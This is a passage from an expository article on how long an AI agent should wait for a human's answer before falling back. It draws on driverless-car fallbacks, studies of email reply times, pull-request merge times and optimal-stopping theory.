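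These are strong reasons not to proceed, but weaker reasons to prefer holding to falling back, because falling back also avoids the doubtful action and can be undone. A pause leaves the decision with people only if someone is there to make it. During the power cut, emergency crews moved some of the stalled cars, although nobody had asked for their advice and they had other work to do.

### What makes a fallback safe

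Retreating is better than holding only if the agent has somewhere suitable to go. Smith illustrates this with the minimal risk condition, which is the term in the engineering standard for levels of driving automation for a stable state that a car can enter when it can't continue its trip. He argues that a car that reaches such a state or keeps moving safely while it waits for remote help belongs at level 4, where the system copes without a human driver. If the car just pauses in a live traffic lane, which a human driver wouldn't do, he thinks level 3 is arguably the better label, since a level 3 system relies on a person to take over. He has pushed for years for the standard to set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition.

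Someone has to prepare the fallback beforehand. The old server is useful only if it is still running, has a complete copy of the data and has passed a test of the switch back. Smith also notes that a federal advisory committee recommended emergency plans for automated transport in late 2024, about a year before the power cut.

The agent must also be able to reach the fallback from where it is, without the missing answer. A car at the kerb can park, but one boxed in at a junction can't, and one that needs remote approval to pull over is still waiting in the same queue. Reaching the fallback is even harder when many agents need it at once. Video from the evening of the power cut showed chaos outside a Waymo depot, and the company brought its cars back in waves. California's new rules also depend on cars being able to retreat. According to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty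 Autonomous Trucks*, officials can close an area electronically, and companies then have two minutes to direct their fleets out of it. A car with no clear way out can't follow that order, even if it arrives in time.

The fallback must be tolerable for a long time, because the answer may never come. A car parked with its motor off can be left far longer than one with its hazard lights on and its battery draining. If the old server cost an extra $10 an hour until someone decided, falling back would beat holding once the expected further wait exceeded 6 hours 40 minutes, slightly later than before. But if nobody ever replied, the extra charges would eventually exceed the cost of the risky overwrite, so the company would need a date by which to make the old server permanent or find someone else to decide.

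All three conditions are easiest to meet before a problem starts. At 4 a.m. on 23 November 2026, five days after its cars had stopped in the flooded streets, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service ahead of the next storms. It gave up fares in Thanksgiving week and did not say when service would resume.

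## How long do people take to answer?

Friday's designers estimated how long its users would take to reply and assumed that replies arrived at a constant rate. Researchers can test that assumption with email, because mail servers log the time of every message. In the largest study, half of all replies came within 47 minutes, but the average reply time was more than 19 hours. Researchers agree that reply times vary this widely but disagree about the exact shape of the distribution and its cause.

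### Two million email users

Kooti, Aiello and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload*, studied 187 million emails exchanged over several months by 1.3 million pairs of Yahoo Mail users, about two million people in all. Both people in each pair had agreed to such research. Each had also sent the other at least five replies, a requirement that kept out spam and automatic mail. The data didn't show which email answered which, so the researchers matched subject lines and looked for the "Re:" that Yahoo adds to replies. If someone sent several messages before getting a reply, they measured the reply time from the first message.

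The most common reply time was two minutes, and the median was 47 minutes. A third of replies arrived within 15 minutes, two-thirds within 164 minutes and more than 90% within a day. But the mean was 1,157 minutes (about 19 hours), and the standard deviation was 19,730 minutes (nearly 14 days).

The mean is 25 times the median, and the standard deviation is 17 times the mean. At a constant response rate, the mean would be 1.4 times the median and the standard deviation would equal the mean. A small number of very late replies make both ratios this large. If everyone in the slowest third had taken a day, the mean would have been at most 540 minutes, less than half the actual mean. So more than half of the total waiting time came after the first 24 hours, when fewer than one reply in ten was still outstanding. Those late replies took over five days on average.

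If the engineer in the database example took as long to reply as Yahoo users do, the median wait would cost the shop $78 and the mean wait $1,928, more than three times the cost of falling back.

These figures cover only messages that got a reply, between people who write to each other regularly. An AI agent that emails an engineer for the first time may wait longer or hear nothing. The mean is less reliable than the median. It leaves out replies that arrived after the records ended, but some of the longest "reply times" it includes may not be replies, because two unrelated conversations with the same subject line count as one. A few such cases can change the mean a lot but hardly affect the median.

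### Nights, weekends and full inboxes

Emails that arrived at night or at the weekend got much slower replies than those that arrived during working hours. An agent can predict this part of the delay from when it sends its question.

The median reply time was 28 minutes on phones, 57 on tablets and 62 on desktop computers, probably because phones alert their owners to new mail. Friday's designers had assumed that people would reply sooner at a workstation. Phone replies were also shorter, with a median of 20 words against 60, so people may save questions that need a long answer until they are at a desk. The median reply time was 56 minutes for emails with attachments and 32 for those without.

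Older people replied more slowly. The median reply time was 13 minutes for teenagers and 47 minutes for people over 50. These figures are hard to compare with the overall median, which was also 47 minutes. The medians for men and women were 24 and 28 minutes, and they couldn't both be below the overall median if all three medians covered the same replies.

The best predictor of reply time was how long the same person had usually taken before. A model that used these histories, along with age, message load and other facts, distinguished replies sent within 15 minutes from those that took more than 164 minutes with 79.5% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

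People who received more mail replied faster, but to a smaller share of it. They answered about a quarter of their email on quiet days, but less than 5% on days with about 100 emails. Much of that mail was advertising, but the share also fell when Kooti and colleagues counted only messages from the user's contacts. A busy person can therefore seem quick to reply, partly because reply times exclude messages that never got a reply, and those might have waited longest. An agent that compared engineers only by their reply times might choose the one least likely to reply.

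### A power law and a to-do list

The dispute over the curve began in 2005, when Barabási, in *The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics*, analysed a much smaller set of emails. It covered 3,188 accounts at a European university over 83 days. He plotted one user's reply times and found that a power law fitted them best:

f(t) ∝ t^(−α), with α about 1

Here f(t) is again the rate at which replies arrive. When α is 1, the rate at 100 minutes is a tenth of the rate at 10 minutes, and as many replies arrive between 10 and 100 minutes as between 100 and 1,000 minutes.

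Statisticians call f(t) the density, so α is a density exponent. The share of questions still unanswered, S(t), falls more slowly, with a tail exponent of α − 1. If the density exponent is 3/2, S(t) is proportional to t^(−1/2), and the wait has to quadruple before the share of open questions halves. Mixing up the two exponents is a serious mistake, because the mean wait is finite with a tail exponent of 3/2 but infinite with a density exponent of 3/2, unless the curve eventually bends down. The curve S(t) = 1/(1 + t/2)², used earlier to illustrate a heavy tail, has a tail exponent of 2 and a density exponent of 3, so it is much milder than the power laws researchers have fitted to correspondence. A power law with a density exponent of exactly 1 has to stop or bend eventually, because otherwise the shares would add up to more than 100%.

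Barabási proposed that long waits arise because people do their most important task first. In his model, a person has a list of tasks with random priorities. At each step, the person does the highest-priority task, and a new one with a random priority replaces it. Urgent tasks get done almost immediately, but an unimportant one can wait a very long time because more important ones keep arriving. If the person nearly always picks the highest-priority task, waiting times follow a power law with density exponent 1, even if the list has only two tasks. If the person picks tasks at random or in order of arrival, very long waits are exponentially rare.

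He also considered whether long emails simply take longer to deal with, but found no link between an email's size and the time to reply. Kooti and colleagues, with much more data, later found that longer messages got slower replies, up to about 200 words. People may still rank their tasks, but the work of reading and answering seems to affect reply times too.

Vázquez, Oliveira and colleagues, in *Modeling bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics*, looked for the same pattern in the letters of Darwin, Einstein and Freud. They counted the next letter to the same correspondent as the reply and measured the delay in days. Delays ranged from days to years, with a density exponent of about 3/2. They suggested that this exponent differs from the one for email because letters can pile up without limit, whereas people can keep only a few tasks in mind. A queue of unlimited length does produce an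 exponent of 3/2 if letters arrive about as fast as the person answers them.

Darwin, Einstein and Freud didn't keep up with their letters, however, and answered between 24% and 32% of them. When the researchers simulated letters arriving faster than a person could answer them, the waiting times still had a power-law tail, but many letters were never answered. Some of the slowest replies may also be spurious, since Vázquez and colleagues say that many of them renewed a long-lost relationship rather than answering a particular letter.

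### Why bursts are not reply times

Much of this research measures the time between one sent message and the next, which is easier to extract from logs than reply times. These gaps are bursty, since people send several messages in quick succession and then none for a long time. Barabási found an exponent of about 1 for both the gaps and the reply times of the same user, but gaps and reply times can differ greatly.

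Suppose the engineer sends ten emails every morning from 9 a.m., three minutes apart. Nine of the ten gaps between emails last three minutes, and the tenth lasts 23 hours 33 minutes. A question that arrives at a random time almost always falls in the long gap, so the agent waits 11½ hours on average, even if the engineer answers in the next email. An agent that forecast the wait from the typical gap would expect an answer in three minutes.

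### Two log-normals

Stouffer, Malmgren and Amaral challenged the power law in a 2005 comment and expanded their argument in *Log-normal statistics in e-mail communication patterns* (2006). They tested the reply times of 724 users in the same university emails and preferred the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. With this distribution, a reply is as likely to take more than ten times the median as less than a tenth of it.

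Stouffer and colleagues compared each user's reply times with a power law, a single log-normal and two overlapping log-normals. In one version of the comparison, they began 95% confident in the power law and updated that confidence after each user. That confidence vanished after 140 users when the alternative was one log-normal, and after 49 when the alternative was two. Two log-normals fitted best, with a large peak near an hour and a smaller one near two days. They describe people as replying within the day, within the next few days, or never.

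The pair of log-normals had an advantage in the test because it has five adjustable numbers for each user, while the power law's exponent was fixed at 1. But the single log-normal, which needs only the average and spread of the logarithms of the reply times, also beat the power law. A more serious problem for both analyses is that the logs don't show which emails are replies. If one person writes on Monday and the other sends something unrelated on Thursday, both analyses count the second email as a reply that took three days. Stouffer and colleagues warned about this, and it may account for part of their second peak.

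They also criticized the to-do list model. With the settings in the original article, someone who sent 100 emails a day would need almost 300 years to settle into the model's long-run pattern. By then, the list would contain only extremely low-priority tasks, and the person would do nearly every new task as soon as it arrived.

Barabási, Goh and Vazquez (2005) had already answered the first version of the criticism in *Reply to Comment on "The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics"*. They agreed that a log-normal may fit some users as well as a power law does. They thought the records were too short to distinguish the two curves, which both fall roughly as 1/t and differ only in how they deviate from it. The log-normal did better mainly at short times, they thought, whereas their own claim was about the tail. They also asked what process would produce a log-normal, which their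 critics hadn't explained.

The reply also proposed a different way to measure the wait. Suppose an email arrives at 9 a.m., and the recipient first checks her mail just before noon and replies immediately. Barabási and his co-authors argued that the email spent less than a minute on her to-do list. They therefore measured the wait from the next email the recipient sent, which they took as a rough sign that she was at her computer. That makes sense for testing a theory about priorities, although Stouffer and colleagues objected that the logs don't record when people read their email. An agent holding for her answer would still have waited nearly three hours.

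The Yahoo figures allow a rough check with far more data. Every curve in the table matches Yahoo's median reply time. The log-normal and the power law also match Yahoo's mean, which requires the power law to start at ten seconds and stop at nine days.

| | Yahoo Mail | Constant rate | One log-normal | Power law, density exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 47 min | 47 min | 47 min | 47 min |
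| Mean | 1,157 min | 68 min | 1,157 min | 1,157 min |
| Standard deviation | 19,730 min | 68 min | 28,500 min | 2,500 min |
| Reply within 15 minutes | 33.5% | 20% | 33% | 40% |
| Reply within 164 minutes | 66.6% | 91% | 69% | 61% |
| Reply within a day | over 90% | almost 100% | 91% | 80% |
| Reply after more than a week | not published | almost 0% | 1.7% | 2.3% |

A constant reply rate fits badly because it implies that fewer than one reply in a billion would take more than a day. The log-normal comes closest, though its most common reply time is about five seconds, which is too fast for anyone to read a question and answer it. A power law that tapers off gradually might fit better than one with an abrupt cutoff. The Yahoo figures also pool two million people, and the curve for a mix of fast and slow correspondents can differ from the curve for any one person.

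### Sleep, weekends and sessions

The critics later proposed their own mechanism. In *A Poissonian explanation for heavy tails in e-mail communication*, Malmgren, Stouffer and colleagues (2009) argued that heavy tails come from daily and weekly routines and don't require people to rank anything. In their model, a person starts an email session at a rate that depends on the hour and the day of the week, then sends several messages in quick succession. They fitted the model to 394 of the university accounts, and a standard statistical test rejected it for one account and the power law for 344. The power law predicted too few gaps of 16 to 32 hours, which are common among people who send email at similar times each working day.

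The model directly describes only the gaps between sent emails, but the same routines must delay replies too. If the engineer's last session of the week ends at 5 p.m. on Friday, a question that arrives at 5:10 waits until Monday, however important it is. The slow replies to Yahoo emails at night and on weekends fit this account.

Priorities and routines can both affect reply times. Formentin, Lovison and colleagues (2013), in *Hidden scaling patterns and universality in written communication*, separated the two by measuring each reply time in messages sent instead of hours. If the engineer sends twelve other emails before answering the agent, the answer counts as the thirteenth message. Time when the engineer sends nothing, such as sleep and weekends, doesn't count. Measured this way, reply times for letters, emails and texts all followed power laws, with density exponents that averaged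 about 3/2 but varied considerably from person to person.

The researchers then converted the times back into hours, using each person's rhythm of activity. Over short times the resulting curve reflected the person's routine, and over long times it had a power-law tail with the same exponent as before. For email, the tail began between three hours and a day. Such a curve could explain why one side saw two peaks and the other a power law. However, the pattern applies to active correspondents with many contacts. Formentin and colleagues found that it does not hold when people write mostly to one partner, because the next message is then nearly always the reply.

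Even a good fit may depend on the precision of the recorded times. In *Are human interactivity times lognormal?*, Blenn and Van Mieghem (2015) studied the time between new followers on Digg, a news-sharing site. The times looked log-normal when recorded to the second but like a power law when grouped by the hour. These were gaps between events, not reply times, but the same problem could affect the exponent of 3/2 for Darwin's and Einstein's letters, which carry only dates.

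### Decisions on AI agents' code

The newest evidence involves AI agents that write software. These agents can open a pull request, a proposed code change that someone then merges into the project or closes. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) analysed 33,596 pull requests by five agents on GitHub, a code-sharing site, from December 2024 to July 2025. Of the merged pull requests, 57.7% were merged within six minutes. Those that drew a review or comment before the merge took a median of 2.2 hours.

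A typical decision probably takes longer than six minutes. Software can merge pull requests automatically, and the records don't show which merges were automatic. Reviews and comments can also come from bots. The figures also leave out pull requests still open at the end of July 2025, some of them only hours old. Russo followed pull requests by humans in some of the same projects until June 2026, and 8% of those that closed by then did so after July 2025.

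Some merge times may also leave out the time developers spent reviewing the code. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used almost the same data and found that 28.3% of the pull requests merged within a minute. The share was 42.9% for OpenAI's Codex and 0.1% for GitHub Copilot, and Codex accounted for nearly all of these instant merges. Codex opens pull requests through the account of the developer who launched it, while Copilot has its own account. Some developers may therefore have checked Codex's code and decided to merge it before the pull request existed.

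How long a pull request stays open depends on the project as well as the agent. Russo found that about two-fifths of the variation for agents' pull requests was between projects, after allowing for differences such as the size of the change. In a project one standard deviation slower than average, the typical wait was about 2.8 times as long for agents and 2.2 times as long for humans. As with email, a forecast based on the recipient's own history should be much better than one based on everybody's.

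More recent data show longer waits. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, followed 2,860 projects until February 2026. The median time to merge an agent's pull request rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to between two and three hours in early 2026. For humans' pull requests, it rose from about five hours to eight. Over the same period, the share of agents' merged pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% to about 12%, slightly below the share for humans' pull requests. Agarwal and colleagues warn that their data do not show why these changes happened, though the obvious explanation is that people began to check the agents' work, which takes time.

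A pull request also differs from the engineer's question because the agent has already finished its work, and often nothing has to stop while it waits. A closer match would be a permission prompt, where a coding agent stops partway through a task to ask the user whether it may run a command. None of these three studies measured how long users take to answer such prompts. Pull request times are a poor substitute, since a user may be watching the screen when the prompt appears or may have left for the day.

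### What doesn't depend on the curve

For email, the choice between the log-normal and the power law matters less to the shop than it did to the researchers. Under both, the median is far below the mean, about 2% of replies are still outstanding after a week, and a long silence makes a prompt answer less likely. They differ most over waits of weeks or months, by which time the closed shop would have lost many times the $600 cost of falling back.

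An agent with enough records of its own engineer's replies can count how often an answer takes more than six hours, without choosing a curve. It would have to include unanswered questions, which the curves here leave out. Even on quiet days, Yahoo's users left about three-quarters of their incoming mail unanswered.

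## Does silence make an answer less likely?

Silence usually makes an answer less likely. Once the time for quick replies has passed, each further hour of silence tends to lower the chance of an answer in the next hour and lengthen the expected remaining wait. The person may be losing interest, but often the agent is just learning that they reply slowly.

### The engineer's response curve

The database example has mostly used a constant rate so far. A more realistic curve for the engineer, and the one the example uses from now on, is

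S(t) = (1 + t)^(−1.5)

with t in hours. Statisticians call it a Lomax distribution, or a Pareto distribution shifted to start at zero. At long times it behaves like a power law with a tail exponent of 1.5. The curve is invented, and it is milder than the email records: 99% of answers arrive within a day, compared with a little over 90% for Yahoo's users. It also leaves out questions that nobody ever answers.

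The response rate follows from the definition. Answers come in at speed −S′(t) = 1.5 · (1 + t)^(−2.5), and dividing by S(t) gives

h(t) = 1.5 / (1 + t)

For the expected further wait, the area under the curve beyond t is 2 · (1 + t)^(−0.5), and dividing that by S(t) gives

m(t) = 2 · (1 + t)

Each silent hour therefore adds two hours to the expected remaining wait. The table compares this curve with a constant rate of 0.5 per hour, which has the same two-hour mean.

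| Silence so far | Still unanswered | Answer in the next hour | Expected further wait | Constant rate: still unanswered | Constant rate: answer in the next hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 65% | 2 hours | 100% | 39% |
| 1 hour | 35% | 46% | 4 hours | 61% | 39% |
| 8 hours | 3.7% | 15% | 18 hours | 1.8% | 39% |
| 24 hours | 0.8% | 6% | 50 hours | 0.0006% | 39% |

At the constant rate, the expected further wait is always two hours. After eight hours without an answer, holding until one comes therefore costs the shop another $200 on average at that rate and $1,800 under the Lomax curve.

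The rest of the distribution stretches along with the mean. Given t hours of silence, the chance that the question stays open for another x hours is

S(t + x) / S(t) = (1 + x / (1 + t))^(−1.5)

which is the original curve slowed down by a factor of 1 + t. After eight hours everything takes nine times as long, so the median further wait has gone from 35 minutes to 5 hours 17 minutes.

If the response rate keeps falling, the expected remaining wait grows as time passes. *A new lifetime model with decreasing failure rate* (2010) cites 1961 work by Watson and Wells for this result. Any given number of minutes from now, an agent that has already waited an hour faces a lower response rate than one that has just asked, so its expected remaining wait is longer.

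### The Lindy effect

Books and buildings can show the same pattern. A book that has been in print for a century will probably outlast one that came out last year. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot called this Lindy's Law in 1982, after an anecdote about comedians' careers, and it is now usually called the Lindy effect. Applied to reply times, it means that the longer a person has been silent, the longer the silence will probably continue.

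People often state the effect as a rule that the future will be as long as the past. In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) points out that this can mean two incompatible things. The expected further wait always equals the wait so far only if the tail exponent is 2, while the median further wait does so only if the exponent is 1. With the engineer's exponent of 1.5, the expected further wait after a long silence is about twice the length of the silence so far, and the median is about 59% of that length.

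The physicist Richard Gott proposed the median version as a general rule for predicting how long things will last when forecasters know only their age. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* objects that forecasters nearly always know more. Gott's rule gave the journal *Nature*, 123 years old in 1993, a 10% chance of publishing for more than another 1,107 years. A compromise between that rule and a constant death rate with a time scale of 60 years gives a 0.2% chance. Whatever the exact figures, a forecast should include any known time scale.

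The objection also applies to an agent. If a question has been open for one minute, Gott's rule gives an even chance of an answer within the next minute, even though the engineer may not have read the question yet. The engineer's curve gives 2.4%. The difference comes from the 1 in 1 + t, which stands for one hour. This is the kind of time scale the critique requires, and the agent has to get it from past replies or from knowing how the engineer works.

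### Finding out who is slow

Suppose two engineers share an inbox, and the agent doesn't know which of them is on duty. One answers at a constant rate of 2 per hour, so a reply takes half an hour on average. The other answers at a constant rate of 0.2 per hour, so a reply takes five hours on average. At first, each is equally likely to be on duty.

The quick engineer leaves a question unanswered for an hour 14% of the time, and the slow one 82% of the time. An hour of silence therefore raises the chance that the slow one is on duty from 50% to 86%. The expected response rate falls from 1.1 to 0.46 per hour, and the expected further wait grows from 2 hours 45 minutes to 4 hours 22 minutes, even though neither engineer has become slower.

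In this case, the expected further wait soon stops growing. After two hours the agent is 97% sure that it has asked the slow engineer, and the expected further wait can never exceed that engineer's five hours. The response rate falls, but the distribution is not heavy-tailed. The wait keeps growing only if there could always be somebody slower. Ord makes the general point that if the rate certainly exceeds some minimum above zero, the tail eventually becomes exponential and the Lindy effect fades.

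The Lomax curve comes from a whole range of engineers. Let each answer at a constant rate λ, and let the rates follow a gamma distribution, a common choice for quantities that are always positive. Its density g(λ) is proportional to λ^(a−1) · e^(−bλ), where a sets the shape and b the scale. An engineer with rate λ leaves a question open for longer than t with probability e^(−λt). Averaging over the engineers gives

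S(t) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) g(λ) dλ = (b / (b + t))^a

With a = 1.5 and b = 1 hour, this is the engineer's curve.

By Bayes' rule, t hours of silence multiply the weight the agent gives each rate λ by e^(−λt). This changes the factor e^(−bλ) in the gamma distribution to e^(−(b+t)λ), so the result is another gamma distribution with b + t in place of b. Its average rate is a/(b + t) = 1.5/(1 + t), the response rate found earlier. An engineer with rate λ takes 1/λ hours on average to reply, so the expected further wait is the average of 1/λ over the new distribution, which is (b + t)/(a − 1) = 2(1 + t) hours.

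Only about 2% of the engineers in this mixture take more than ten hours to answer on average, but they make up 39% of those who haven't answered after eight hours.

The gamma distribution is convenient but not essential. For any mixture of constant rates,

h′(t) = −Var(λ | T > t)

so the response rate falls at a speed equal to the variance of the rates among people who are still silent. A variance can't be negative, so the response rate can't rise. It stays level only if everyone still silent has the same rate.

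### Seventeen air conditioners

This explanation came from a puzzle about machine failures. Engineers expect equipment to wear out, but in some failure records, machines seemed less likely to fail the longer they had run. In 1963 the statistician Frank Proschan examined one such case, the air-conditioning systems of 17 Boeing 720 airliners. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (Lindqvist, 2006) describes his analysis.

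Proschan tested each plane separately and found no significant trend in the times between failures. He then pooled the times from all the planes and found that they fitted a single constant rate badly (p = 0.007), using a test that is sensitive to falling rates. He concluded that each system failed at a constant rate but that "to each plane may correspond a different failure rate". In the same year, Barlow, Marshall and Proschan published the theorem behind this argument, that a mixture of constant rates always has a falling rate.

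A later analysis in Lindqvist's article gives mostly the same result. It fits a gamma distribution to the differences between planes and finds that their failure rates varied by about a third of the average. It also finds a slight tendency for failures to become more frequent over time (p = 0.022). So the pooled rate fell even though the systems were, if anything, getting worse. The engineers' rates in the example vary much more than the planes' did, by about 80% of the average.

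The same effect can occur even when each person becomes more likely to answer as time passes, as an engineer might if they feel guiltier every hour. Ord shows that if each person's rate of answering rises in proportion to the time elapsed, but the agent doesn't know how steeply, the pooled curve can still have a power-law tail, with an exponent of 2. The effect disappears only if the individual rates rise exponentially or faster.

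### Fading interest

An engineer can also become less ready to answer as time passes, because new mail pushes the question down the screen or because the engineer assumes that the agent has found the answer elsewhere. This is a change in the engineer, whereas in the gamma mixture only the agent's information changes, or as Ord puts it, "The change is in the observer, not in the object being observed."

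For a single question, the cause doesn't change the forecast. Both explanations can produce exactly the same S(t), and the agent needs only S(t) to work out how long it is likely to wait.

The cause does matter for the next question. Suppose the engineer answers after eight hours, and a week later the agent has something else to ask. If all engineers are alike and their interest in any one question fades, the expected wait for the new question is two hours again. If engineers differ, the slow answer is evidence that this one tends to be slow. In the gamma calculation, an answer adds 1 to a and the hours it took to b, so the expected wait for the new question is 9/(2.5 − 1) = 6 hours. If the first answer had taken six minutes, the expected wait would be 44 minutes.

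One silence isn't enough for the agent to tell the two explanations apart. Lindqvist notes that even a series of events from a single system can't fully separate an unusual rate from a rate that depends on what has happened before. Pooling everyone's records doesn't help either, because a mixture of falling rates also has a falling rate, according to *On ageing properties of lifetime distributions* (2021). The agent needs several reply times from each of several people, as Proschan had several failures from each plane. If each person's own replies look memoryless but some people are slower than others, fading is probably not the explanation.

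The email studies suggest that differences between people only partly explain the wide spread in reply times. Yahoo users' past reply times were the best guide to their later ones, as one would expect if people differ. But Stouffer and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each user and still found widely spread reply times. Some of that spread could come from differences between questions. In Barabási's to-do list model, for instance, each task has a fixed priority from the start, so an agent that gets no answer for a long time can infer that the engineer probably ranked its question low, but it learns little about the engineer.

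### When the rate goes up again

The Lomax curve's response rate starts at its highest point and only falls, which is unrealistic because nobody can answer a question in the first second. With a log-normal distribution, the rate starts at zero, rises to a peak and then falls, so silence during the first few minutes is no reason for pessimism. If the median is one hour and about two-thirds of replies take between 22 minutes and 2 hours 43 minutes, the rate climbs to 0.84 per hour over the first 37 minutes and is down to 0.31 per hour after eight hours.

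How long the rise lasts depends on how spread out the reply times are. The single log-normal that matched Yahoo's median and mean has such a wide spread that its rate peaks after about five seconds, so for that curve the rise makes no practical difference.

The response rate can rise a second time when reply times follow a mixture of two log-normals. Suppose four answers in five centre on one hour and the fifth centres on two days, somewhat like the two groups that Stouffer and colleagues found. If the logarithms of the times have standard deviations of 0.7 and 0.5, the response rate is 0.76 per hour after one hour, 0.002 after twelve hours and 0.03 after 48. An agent that extrapolated from the first twelve hours would expect almost no answers on the second day, when the late ones are starting to arrive. The rule that a mixture of constant rates always has a falling rate doesn't apply here,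 because neither group answers at a constant rate.

Sleep has a larger and more predictable effect. Suppose the agent asks its question at 11 p.m., the engineer sleeps until 7 a.m., and the Lomax curve starts only then. Leaving the following night aside, the expected further wait is ten hours at 11 p.m. and three hours at 6 a.m. If the agent treated the seven silent hours as ordinary waiting time, its estimate at 6 a.m. would be 16 hours. Quick and slow engineers are equally silent while they are asleep, so the agent learns nothing overnight about which kind it has asked and should count only the hours in which an answer was possible.

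Interpreting silence is harder when the agent doesn't know the engineer's time zone or holidays. Silence is then also evidence that the engineer is off work, and a reply may become more likely once they return.

### Infinite averages

If the tail is heavy enough, the expected wait is infinite even though every question eventually gets an answer. When the probability of still waiting after t hours is S(t) = (1 + t)^(−α), the mean wait is 1/(α − 1) hours for α above 1. It is 2 hours at α = 1.5, 10 hours at 1.1 and 100 hours at 1.01. At α = 1 or below, the area under S(t), which equals the mean wait, is infinite. The median changes much less, rising from 35 minutes at α = 1.5 to one hour at α = 1.

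In the gamma mixture, the tail exponent α is the shape a, and the mean wait becomes infinite when too many people have reply rates close to zero, even though each person's own average wait is finite. A seemingly neutral starting assumption can also produce an infinite mean. Ord shows that if an unknown rate is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some maximum, the tail exponent is 1, which makes the expected wait infinite before the agent has asked anyone.

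Any finite list of completed reply times has a finite average, even if the true average is infinite. In that case, the average of the list does not settle as more replies are recorded. With a tail exponent of 1, it tends to grow by about 2.3 hours each time the number of records increases tenfold.

Even without a reply, a real wait ends once an answer would no longer be useful, for example because the company cancels the move or the shop closes for good. This cut-off makes the average wait finite, but the average can depend heavily on when the cut-off comes. The table gives the average time an agent would hold if it waited for an answer or the end of the job, whichever came first.

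| | Tail exponent 1.5 | Tail exponent 1 | Tail exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median response time | 35 min | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| Average hold, job ends after a day | 1.6 hours | 3.2 hours | 8 hours |
| Average hold, job ends after a week | 1.8 hours | 5.1 hours | 24 hours |
| Average hold, job ends after a year | 2.0 hours | 9.1 hours | 185 hours |
| Average hold, job never ends | 2 hours | Infinite | Infinite |

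The cut-off hardly matters for the engineer's curve, but it would matter if the exponent were 0.5, which corresponds to the density exponent of 3/2 that researchers found for Darwin's and Einstein's letters. Half of all answers would still arrive within three hours, yet holding for up to a week would cost the shop $2,400 on average, and holding for up to a year about $18,500.

Most of the Lindy effect also remains when there is a cut-off. With a tail exponent of 1 and a job that ends after a week, the expected further hold after eight silent hours is 26 hours. It keeps growing until the agent has waited two and a half days, then shrinks as the end of the job approaches. An agent that holds until the end has waited the whole week without getting an answer.

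## When should the agent stop waiting?

The agent should stop waiting once the expected harm from waiting a little longer exceeds the expected benefit. In the database example, that happens after eight hours without a reply. For other requests, the same reasoning gives limits from zero to several days.

### The next moment of holding

Suppose the question is still open at time t, and the agent considers holding for a very short time dt before it falls back. Holding that long costs c · dt. The answer arrives in the meantime with probability h(t) · dt, and if it does, the agent avoids F, the cost of falling back. It should therefore hold as long as

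h(t) · F > c

*A model for rational abandonments from invisible queues* (Mandelbaum and Shimkin, 2000) derives the same condition for telephone callers on hold. A caller should hang up when the response rate drops to the cost of waiting divided by the value of getting through.

With F = $600 and c = $100, the agent should hold while the response rate is above one answer per six hours. The engineer's rate, 1.5/(1 + t) per hour, drops to that level at t = 8.

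The comparison also works for whole hours. After three hours of silence, there is a 28% chance of an answer in the next hour, so waiting that hour saves $171 on average. It costs $84 on average, less than a full hour's cost, because the answer may arrive partway through. After twelve hours, the chance falls to 11%, and waiting another hour would save $63 and cost $95 on average.

F is the cost that an answer avoids, which can be less than $600. If the engineer said to go back to the old server in a quarter of answers, an answer would save only $450 on average, and the limit would drop to 5 hours 45 minutes. c is the cost of the next hour, whatever the earlier hours cost. If the shop's hourly loss started at $100 and doubled every two hours, the limit would be about 2 hours 37 minutes.

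Scerri and colleagues' condition for taking a decision back, here c · m(t) > F, is met much earlier, as soon as the silence exceeds two hours. It compares falling back now with holding until the answer comes, but the agent can also hold a while longer and fall back if there is still no answer. After two silent hours, falling back immediately and holding until the answer comes would each cost another $600 on average, while holding for up to six more hours before falling back would cost $369.

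### Why the next moment is enough

An agent that looks only one step ahead can stop too early. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a textbook chapter, has an example in which the reward is 1 for stopping now, 0 for stopping at the next step and 2 for stopping at the step after that. An agent that compares only the first two rewards stops now and gets 1 instead of 2.

This can't happen if, once stopping beats continuing for one more step, it also does so at every later step. Chow and Robbins introduced this condition in 1961, and problems that meet it are called monotone. The proof for a problem with a last step works backwards. At the second-to-last step, stopping beats continuing to the last one. At the step before that, the best the agent can do by continuing is therefore to stop one step later, which is worse than stopping immediately. The same argument applies at each earlier step, back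 to the present.

The condition can hold even if waiting is worthwhile at first. *Monotone Multiple Stopping and Last-Success Problems* (2026) emphasizes that the expected payoff may still grow before the stopping point. For the shop, holding is worthwhile for the first eight hours but not after that.

Chow and Robbins worked with separate steps, and Ross extended the idea to continuous time in 1971. For a single unanswered question, though, a direct proof is short. If the agent holds for at most L hours and then falls back, its expected cost is

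C(L) = c ∫₀ᴸ S(t) dt + F · S(L)

The first term is the average cost of the hours spent holding, and the second is the cost of falling back multiplied by the chance of having to. Extending the limit from L₁ to L₂ changes the expected cost by

C(L₂) − C(L₁) = ∫ S(t) · [c − h(t) · F] dt, taken from L₁ to L₂

The bracket is negative before eight hours and positive afterwards, so extending the wait lowers the cost up to eight hours and raises it after that. No plan does better than a fixed limit, because until the answer comes the agent learns only that more time has passed. It can set the limit when it asks the question and has no reason to change it later.

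The same rule applies when there is a deadline. *The Monotone Case Approach for the Solution of Certain Multidimensional Optimal Stopping* (2017) points out that in monotone problems the one-step rule is best for every time horizon. If the company required a decision within five hours, the agent should hold for all five, but if it allowed a week, the agent should still stop waiting after eight hours.

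If the response rate and waiting cost are both constant, h(t) · F is either always greater than c or never greater, so the agent should either hold indefinitely or not hold at all, as Scerri and colleagues found.

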